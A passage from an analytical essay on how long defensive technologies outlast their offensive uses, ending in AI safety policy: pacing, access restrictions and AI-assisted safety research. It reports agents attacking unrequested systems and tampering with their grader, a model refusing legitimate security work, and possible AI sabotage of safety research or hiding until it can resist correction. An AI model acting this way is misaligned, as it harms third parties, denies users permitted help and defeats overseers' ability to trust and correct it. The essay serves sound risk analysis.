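| Anthrax cultures | 1881 | 1915 | 34 years | application | not known | First World War |
| Mustard gas chemistry | 1942 | 1917 | −25 years | defensive | some 30 years | harm came first |
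| Radar | 1939 | 1943 | 3 years 5 months | application | 4½ years, before the clock starts | compact short-wave sets |
| Chaff | July 1943 | July 1943 | 0 | defensive | – | one raid did both |
| Corona (nuclear attack) | 1961 | none | over 65 years | application | – | open |
| Vela | 1963 | none | over 63 years | application | – | open |
| Public satellite images | 2005 | 2008 | 3 years | application | – | Mumbai attack |
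| Gene splicing | 1982 | none | over 44 years | application | – | open |
| AI-rewritten toxins | 2023 | 2024 | 13 months | discovery | under 13 months | defenders published |
| Hidden attack on DES | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | discovery | 3 years | academics found it |
| Short DES key | 1977 | 1998 (demonstration) | 21 years | public warning | over 21 years | EFF's machine |
| Public-key encryption | 1989 | 2006 | about 16 years | application | – | Gpcode |
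| Quantum attack on RSA | 1994 | none | over 32 years | public warning | unfinished | open |
| MD5 | 2004 | 2010 | 6 years | public warning | 8 years | Flame |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | none | over 21 years | public warning | 12 years for websites | open |
| Zero-days of 2008–11 | disclosure | first attack | −312 days on average | time to exploit | – | harm came first |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012 | 2016 | at most 4 years | application | – | pirated copies |
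| WannaCry patch | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days | time to exploit | over 105 days for the slowest | stolen exploit |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months | diffusion lag | – | outsiders' copy |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | 143 days | diffusion lag | 45 days (Mozilla) to years | GLM-5.3 |
| Weaknesses announced in December 2026 | 2026 | not known | not known | discovery | months to years | open |

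### Secrecy

The attack on DES is the best evidence that secrecy lengthens a lead, since IBM's customers had a 16-year lead only because the people who knew of the attack kept quiet. But both air forces held off using chaff even though the idea was hardly a secret, which is evidence against that explanation.

In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis for the US Air Force's Air University, Brow (2017) compared how long three technologies gave one country an edge over its rivals. American leaders expected their monopoly on atomic bombs to last much longer than it did. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, after the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it at least two years' notice that a plutonium bomb was possible. Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, kept their edge for more than a decade after the United States revealed them in 1988. Brow concluded that secrecy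 prolongs an advantage only slightly, and that building the technology into an organisation and a strategy matters more, as Dowding did with radar.

There are only three cases, and they concern military advantages, which are not the same as defensive leads. Some of the dates are also debatable. Brow ends the stealth advantage in 2002, partly because a research institute published its first papers on countermeasures that year, but Serbian forces had already shot down a stealth aircraft in 1999. Still, the atomic bomb is a useful contrast with DES. The Soviet government knew what to look for and had well-placed spies, while few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, so hardly anyone could have discovered IBM's secret by chance.

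### Defences that give the attack away

Some defences, such as software patches, cannot stay secret because using them reveals the attack they guard against. GLM-5.3 needed as little as 12 hours to turn a public Firefox fix into a working attack. IBM's S-boxes were also public from March 1975, but 15 years passed before an outsider published the attack they were designed to resist. The difference is probably that attackers can compare a patch with the older version, which narrows the search to a few lines of code, while the S-boxes were 512 numbers without an explanation.

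Publishing can also help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes how the legal scholar Peter Swire compared software with minefields. Swire argued that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to hide anyway and other programmers can help fix them, but an army that published a map of its landmines would learn little in return. Keeping the DES attack secret hurt defenders, because the designers of FEAL could have used the information. Swire's argument is weaker when outsiders can find flaws much faster than anyone can repair them, as they could by 2026.

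### Missing pieces, cost and skill

An offensive use may depend on another invention. Brow dates the first practical radar to 1904, when Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated one in Germany, but bombers could not map a city with radar until they had a compact source of very short waves, almost 40 years later. Ransomware attackers also needed a way to reach victims and collect their money. By contrast, the anthrax saboteurs of 1915 used methods that had been available for more than 20 years.

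This explanation is also too easy to apply in hindsight, because people can say that any attack that has not yet happened lacks something. One example is the common belief that the lack of Bitcoin had held ransomware back.

High cost seems to have protected DES, since no criminal is known to have built a machine to find its keys before EFF did. But the attack at Fort Pitt came late even though it cost almost nothing and relied on old knowledge. The need for skill is also an unreliable barrier, because only one attacker has to have it and others can copy the result, as happened with WannaCry.

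### Motive, restraint and "strategic latency"

Defensive use of anthrax led offensive use by 34 years, probably mostly because the countries that knew how to grow it were at peace with each other. Gaps may also be long because would-be attackers have easier methods, as Wes Spain argues in a chapter of *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018) that compares two threats officials had warned about for decades.

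| Weapon | Known attacks on civilians | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder-fired missiles, since 1975 | 40 aircraft hit | about 28 crashes, more than 800 deaths |
| Germs used by non-state groups or individuals, since 1945 | 2 | 5 deaths, 768 injuries |

The two germ attacks were a cult's poisoning of restaurant food in Oregon in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001. Spain notes that explosives, which date from the ninth century, remain much more common. He thinks experts overestimate new weapons because they study the technology and neglect the people who would have to use it. Analysts also have an incentive to warn, since colleagues forgive a false alarm more readily than a missed attack. Government precautions must explain some of the difference between forecasts and attacks, but Spain doubts they explain all of it.

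Software shows a similar pattern. In August, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of reported flaws had risen sharply but the number attackers used had not. Criminals who can already break in with an old flaw have little reason to learn to use a new one. However, the PaperCut campaign came later that month, and counts of known attacks always miss some.

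Ransomware is the main evidence against motive as an explanation for the gaps. In 1989, someone tried to extort money by scrambling computer files, so the motive existed 17 years before the ransomware Gpcode used RSA.

*Strategic Latency and World Order* (Davis, 2011) uses "strategic latency" to describe technologies that could give a country a military or economic advantage but remain untapped. Scores of countries ran nuclear reactors, but only nine had acquired nuclear arsenals. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil came close to building weapons and stopped. Armies quickly adopted rockets, radar and computers. They made little use of drugs that would leave an enemy confused or unconscious, although the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to develop them. Davis concludes that lack of access to the technology was not the main limit on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

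It is harder to establish what does limit them. Davis suggests cost, doubtful military value, domestic politics and international norms, but admits that nobody understands the restraint well enough to predict how long it will last. A norm against germ weapons may have helped keep gene splicing out of war. But it did not stop the Soviet programme, and NTI points out that the treaty behind it still has no system for monitoring compliance.

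Fear of retaliation delayed the use of chaff, the one very well-documented case of such fear working. Davis expects insecurity to end latency faster than anything else. If so, a norm is least reliable in a crisis, when people most need it. Some countries may also deliberately keep the ability to build a weapon quickly. Davis describes Japan as "a few screwdriver turns" from a nuclear weapon, so one political decision could end decades of restraint.

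### How many people must act

The number of people who must install a defence affects deployment time more than it affects the lead. IBM protected every DES user with one design. A handful of companies repaired the tools for screening DNA orders, and a few browser makers forced websites worldwide to stop using SHA-1. Hospitals had to patch their own computers against WannaCry, and hundreds of volunteer projects had to review the reports they received from Claude.

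Microsoft is a counterexample, because it controlled the licensing system that still used MD5 and took eight years to remove MD5 from it. The British army could order soldiers to be vaccinated against typhoid and still took more than a decade. Having few installers helps only if they know where the weakness is and agree that it matters. Even so, this explanation fits the cases better than the others. Every defence in the table that depended on many separate organisations was still incomplete when the lead ended.

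### When both sides invest more

New tools often help attackers and defenders at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model what happens when both sides put more effort into finding software flaws. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Each side searches at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of these is

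$$S = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 × 5/10 = 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 × 2/10 = 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 × 0/10 = 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two people who each find a few flaws will rarely find the same ones. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who has by then found most of them. Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that defenders gained little by searching for flaws because attackers were unlikely to know the same ones. In the model, this holds while both sides search lightly.

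Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions. An attacker with a small army can mass it at a gap in a thinly held front, but a large enough defending army leaves no gaps. The pattern appears if fully covering a point stops an attack there and the defender has the resources to cover every point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough of them to stop every missile. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, then on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100. Some uses of biology may be similar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*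 cites one study that finds attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

For software, the model predicts that automated search will help attackers at first and defenders later, if defenders eventually find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Defenders would do better if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, but there is little good evidence on whether they do. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's 37,966 findings, or 4.4 per cent, but most of those findings were unchecked, and some duplicates may have repeated Claude's own findings.

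A larger problem is that the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose defenders repair only a share *f* of the flaws they find. As long as neither side has found everything, the formula becomes

$$S = A \times \left(1 - f \times \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

By 2 November 2026, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. That share should rise, since many of the reports were recent. If both sides found all ten flaws and defenders repaired 12 per cent of them, the attacker could still use 10 × (1 − 0.12) = 8.8, compared with zero in the original model. When both sides increase their effort equally, the increase eventually favours defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises a related doubt, that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that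 invest in defence.

### Why an average would mislead

The average gap depends so much on which cases are included that a planner could use it to support almost any policy. Eight of the completed gaps in the table are between a first protective use and a first harmful one, in either order. They average just under ten years, but none is within five years of that figure, and the median is less than four years. Leaving out smallpox lowers the average to about five years. Adding the unfinished gaps for Corona, Vela and gene splicing to the eight, at their lengths so far, raises it to about 23.

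An average can mislead even when the cases are much more alike. The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied lasted 6.9 years on average, but the summary of RAND's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* reports that no feature of a flaw indicated whether its life would be long or short. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a source at the exploit supplier Exodus put the usual figure at about one year and the maximum at three. How long the flaws are observed also matters. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that 40 per cent of the flaws in RAND's data eventually became public, although only 5.7 per cent did so in a typical year.

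The cases in the table are also a poor sample, because they are known mainly for having caused harm or alarm. Few people write about defensive technologies that have not been turned into weapons, such as the lightning rod, so the table is missing many long leads that have not ended. It is also missing secret attacks, which biases it in the opposite direction. The 22 cases are not independent, since seven concern cryptography and several involve the NSA. The table also mixes measures, so a discovery lead of 16 years is not equivalent to an application lead of 16 years.

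A fairer study would draw its technologies from a list made before anyone knew how they would turn out. A researcher could take 200 inventions at random from an old patent register or encyclopaedia, define protection and harm, and have two people independently date each invention's first protective and first harmful use. The study would exclude inventions that never protected anyone and count separately those that did harm first.

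The rest could include unfinished leads through what statisticians call survival analysis. Suppose ten technologies begin by protecting people, and two of them do harm within ten years. Eight out of ten, or 80 per cent, have survived the first decade. Four of those eight are only ten years old, so they drop out of the calculation at that point. If one of the other four does harm in its second decade, 75 per cent survive that decade, and the estimated chance of a lead longer than 20 years is

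$$0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60$$

The four young technologies count only for the years observed so far, so no one has to guess when their leads will end. Secret uses would still be missing from the data. Choosing inventions at least 50 years old would reduce that problem, because governments have released more of the relevant files, but it would exclude nearly all software.

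## Whether AI safety plans can count on a lead

Many plans for AI safety rely on a defensive lead, although nobody knows how long a typical one lasts. The idea dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development in a paper on threats to human survival. He doubted that governments could permanently stop a technology that many people wanted, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons ready before many countries could make the weapons, and vaccines and sensors ready before new germ weapons. His plan relies on governments and research funders to create an application lead long enough to install the defences.

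A plan that counts on a defensive lead works only if the protective technology can advance without the dangerous one. That was impossible for anthrax in 1881, because Pasteur had to grow virulent bacteria to show that his vaccine worked.

In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues restated the policy in a way that partly answers this difficulty. They distinguished between technologies that defend against a danger, those that make a dangerous technology safer, and those that replace it, as wind power can replace coal. Their version focuses on relative timing, so delaying a danger by two years is worth as much as finishing the defence two years sooner. Funders and governments would still have to judge in advance which technologies are dangerous.

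Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was less willing to trust governments with that judgement. In 2023 he proposed *defensive acceleration*, or building technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. Examples are clean indoor air and software that is harder to break into. His plan depends on these technologies spreading before attackers act, but deployment is usually slow when millions of people have to adopt a technology.

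### Adapting to what cannot be stopped

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that dangerous AI capabilities will spread. It defines *adaptation* as reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can avoid the attack by making its employees' contact details harder to find, defend against it by training staff to recognise such emails, and limit the damage by putting false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals.

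The third kind of measure can still help when there is no lead, because it works after an attack has succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues' plan therefore requires less warning than Bostrom's, but it requires action from many more people and organizations, including companies, governments and the public.

Helen Toner proposed in 2025 that this work has a time limit, which she called the adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she describes it as the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Governments could use this time to help power companies improve their security, for example, or to stockpile masks. She says the buffer can be lengthened if developers delay the wide release of a capability, or if researchers predict the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it.

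Toner's own example from biology shows how slow preparation can be even after a clear prediction. In February 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had begun. She suggested screening DNA orders as one defence. The American rules requiring this for federally funded purchases take full effect in October 2027, 32 months after the warning.

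Toner allows that the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

### How a capability becomes cheap

AI safety plans that count on a lead assume that responsible organisations will usually have a dangerous capability before attackers do. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made the main argument for this in their 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and training methods make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of capability, so more people can afford it. They call this the *access effect*. The same improvements also let the richest developers train better models for the money they already spend, which is the *performance effect*.

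Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model with a new capability, and the cost of training a model with that capability falls tenfold every two years. (The cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-3 fell about that fast between 2020 and 2022.) A company with $100 million can train one after two years, and a group with $10 million can after four. But by then the first company can spend $1 billion on a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. It has lost its monopoly on the old capability, but it has probably found new capabilities and can use its better model to defend against people who have the old one.

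This argument implies who will be first but not by how much. Its simplest form also depends on developers being able to use only models they have trained themselves, an assumption that Pilz and colleagues later relax. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, avoids the cost of training it. Some dangerous capabilities also don't need an expensive model. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did, so a small laboratory could be the first to build something similar.

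The largest developers may reach a point where better models no longer improve protection, and smaller groups can then catch up. The leaders could still run many more copies of their models than an attacker could. That would help them search software for flaws, but perhaps not treat a poison that has no antidote.

Attackers also have to pay to run a model, and this cost has been falling faster than the cost of training did in the GPT-3 example. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the price of reaching a given score on a set of AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. Suppose that finding a way into a certain kind of system costs $100,000 in computing when a leading model first manages it, and that a criminal gang can afford $1,000. The price must fall 100-fold, which at that rate takes

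$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 13} \approx 1.8 \text{ years}$$

The gang would probably not have to wait that long, because prices fall fastest at first. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a performance level is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those two points, the gang would wait about 16 months. Some prices have fallen faster. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75 per cent accuracy cost 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

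Roodman and Bye measured the cost of answering exam questions, playing chess and solving puzzles. The cost of breaking into a computer may not fall at the same rate. Defenders also get no time under this calculation if the capability is cheap from the start. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox for about $1,000 a time within weeks of its release. For hacking, defenders therefore depend more on open-weight models trailing closed ones by a few months than on the price of computing.

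### Who should have the best models

If the lead lasts only a few months, it matters a great deal who can use the best models in that time. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. As Toner summarises their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models against theft, and safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks.

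Toner thinks this cannot last, because the restriction applies to a fixed level of capability that keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares it to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks restrictions on the most advanced models are more practical, because training one still takes an enormous number of chips.

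She does support short delays, and she suspects that many advocates of tighter control want little more than that. They may talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable than talking about AI taking over. If so, part of the dispute is a misunderstanding, though Hendrycks and his co-authors clearly meant indefinite control.

The best evidence for briefly restricting access to a model is that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox months before anyone could download a comparable model. If Anthropic had released the model's weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as Mozilla.

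Joshua Saxe, who writes on AI and computer security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting the use of AI models for cybersecurity hurts defenders more than attackers. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation without it, as companies discover when they pay for a test of their own security. Serious attackers avoid closed models anyway, because the providers watch for abuse, and they can strip the safeguards from open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

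Saxe's best evidence is that criminals had been able to use AI to write deceptive messages for several years, but it had not transformed what they did. He published this in July 2026, before the PaperCut campaign, in which one attacker's AI agents broke into hundreds of organisations. That campaign weakens his claim that AI had mostly made small improvements to existing methods, but it supports his claim about access, because the attacker used an open-weight DeepSeek model, so Anthropic's restrictions made no difference.

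There is also some evidence that restrictions hinder defenders. Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy examine the software he was repairing, and he turned to DeepSeek's model. Anthropic has since given vetted security professionals fuller access, but vetting takes time, and a volunteer who maintains one small program may never apply.

Every excluded defender loses five months of searching for flaws under a five-month restriction, which delays only those attackers who would have used the restricted model and could have got past its monitoring. Restriction is therefore most useful when a few organisations, such as browser makers, can repair software that everyone uses, and when the developer does not yet have reliable safeguards. Both were true of Mythos Preview in April. The case for restriction is much weaker once safeguards work, or when thousands of organisations each have to search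 their own systems.

Saxe goes further and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he warns, much of the democratic world may come to run on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls and could use for sabotage. His warning is worth taking seriously, but he supports it with a hypothetical scenario, and releasing the weights would immediately and permanently end the defenders' lead. The case for giving more defenders monitored access to closed models doesn't depend on his warning.

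### Slowing development

Developers can also try to gain time by building new models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to do this because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it making their models safer.

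Two months later Anthropic delayed pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

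The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its other research, so it can keep improving its methods and use them when pretraining starts. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

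Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain the general problem while discussing a different plan, a limit on how good pretraining may become. Researchers would keep discovering better methods that they were not yet allowed to use, so progress could quickly return close to its old path if the limit ended or a company broke it. Companies could also keep improving their existing models through later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because a temporary delay gives people time to work even if faster progress follows.

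The project's forecasting model has produced estimates for other measures. Gould and Bostock (2026) used it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to study waiting periods, which bar a company from using a new model to improve future ones for a set time after training it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

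| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each model | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
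| 60–90-day wait after each model | full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities | rapid self-improvement of AI | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures roughly agree with those of Gould and Bostock, but both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland warns that the uncertainty is large. His figures for waiting periods also assume that companies keep observing them throughout the period of rapid progress. His figure for the longest wait further assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day wait, as an experiment. Gould and Bostock say that even a 60-day wait gains only about four months, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

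In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85, when the driver needs to stop.

Amodei considers stopping AI development impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build the most powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would rather pause immediately and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

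Delaying the leading models does not by itself lengthen the defenders' lead over attackers, and may shorten it. Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed model by 180 days. If the closed model arrives 42 days late and its followers keep to their own schedule, the lead becomes

$$180 - 42 = 138 \text{ days}$$

A leader that slows down loses less of its lead if its followers slow down too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect Chinese companies to slow down because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable methods to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) adds that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, which a pause would not remove.

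If Lifland is right that Anthropic's delay changes the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, neither effect is large in this case. The delay would then be useful mainly for what Anthropic does during the six weeks. Better protection against theft could matter more than the delay, since a thief who copied the model's weights would eliminate the defenders' lead.

Companies could also do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company moves some computing power from serving customers to safety research, most of it early on. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent if it was 75 per cent to begin with, or to 14 per cent if it was 25 per cent. Slowing capability research as well improves the result by at most one percentage point under the best rule Gan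 tested. These figures are not forecasts. They follow from the model's assumptions and depend on safety research making AI safer. More computing power may also be a poor substitute for time if researchers need years of experience with powerful models to understand them.

### When the system itself is the danger

The lead in Toner's plan exists because terrorists and criminals get new capabilities later than the largest companies do. She says explicitly that her argument does not cover the danger of an AI system escaping human control. A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, has its capabilities from the day it is trained. Its developers and the possible attacker receive them together, so the usable lead is

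$$0 - \text{deployment time} < 0$$

unless the defence is already in place. The argument of Pilz and colleagues then has the opposite implication. It is reassuring about misuse that the largest developers reach new capabilities first, but it also means that their own computers are where a system capable of evading control will probably first appear.

The agents that Amodei described also tried to break into the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet. That forecast is uncertain, but the incident happened without a criminal or a leaked model.

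Bernardi and colleagues apply adaptation to one form of loss of control, in which AI systems gradually make more and more decisions for people. That could leave time to notice and respond. There would be much less time if a system hid what it was doing until it could resist correction, and the damage might be impossible to repair.

Defensive work is also hard to begin early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Vaccine makers also have to wait for a new germ to appear, but they can expect the germ in their laboratory to behave much like the one outside, whereas a new AI system may behave differently from the weaker one researchers studied.

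### Using AI for safety research

If researchers can learn about the next generation of AI by studying the current one, they might also use the current one to do the research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed such a plan in 2025. He expected a period in which AI systems are good enough to help substantially with safety but not yet able to overpower people who take precautions. He argued that companies and governments should use that period to put as much AI labour as possible into aligning new systems, measuring their dangers and making it easier to hold development back.

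The lead in Carlsmith's plan is the time between when AI becomes useful and when it becomes uncontrollable. The developers of the leading models would have to use most of this lead, because they have those models first. But the same AI systems also speed up the development of more powerful ones, so if companies devote nearly all their AI labour to capabilities, the lead may end before the safety work is finished.

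Anthropic's 14-day wait can be seen as a small attempt to favour safety research. The company promises not to use a new model to improve the capabilities of future ones during those two weeks, but it can still use the model for safety. Unlike most policies for controlling the order in which technologies are developed, this one needs only a decision by the company that trained the model. A stronger version would give safety researchers first use of each model for months.

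Among other reasons, Carlsmith thinks his plan might fail because AI systems may become good at improving AI before they become good at making it safe, in which case the useful period might be very short. Capability research has a practical advantage because researchers can quickly see from a better test score that an idea worked, while it is much harder to test in advance whether a method will keep a more powerful system under control.

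People may also fail to recognise bad safety research, especially if they rely on AI because the problem is too difficult for them. The AI could be honestly mistaken, or it could be misaligned and sabotage the work while appearing to help. Suppose an AI system completes 200 pieces of safety work, that 2 per cent contain deliberate faults, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of those faults. Each piece then has a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a fault that nobody catches, and the chance of at least one in the whole project is

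$$1 - 0.998^{200} \approx 0.33$$

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why good reviewers may not be enough if one hidden fault can ruin the result. The real chance could be higher, since a capable saboteur would put its faults where reviewers were least likely to look. It could be lower if the project did not depend on every piece, or if reviewers who found one fault became suspicious of the rest. A browser maker can replace a bad patch the next day, but a company that uses a faulty method to align its next model may then rely on that model to check its successor.

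Developers can reduce this problem by giving the AI tasks whose results people can test, such as finding security holes or building tools that detect deception. They can also have weaker models check the work of stronger ones, since weaker models are less able to plan sabotage. These precautions make the plan more credible for the early work than for the last and most difficult part, when people would rely on AI to judge systems that neither they nor the weaker models understood.

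If safety researchers refused to use AI while companies kept using it to improve AI, humans would have to keep up with machines. Carlsmith's plan is therefore hard to reject outright, and the main disagreement is about how much time it needs. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two, used well, would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland does not expect AI labour to produce a reliable method of aligning superintelligence in that time, and calls the companies' plans for using such labour "nebulous". Larsen and Dean's cap would provide about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a longer slowdown.
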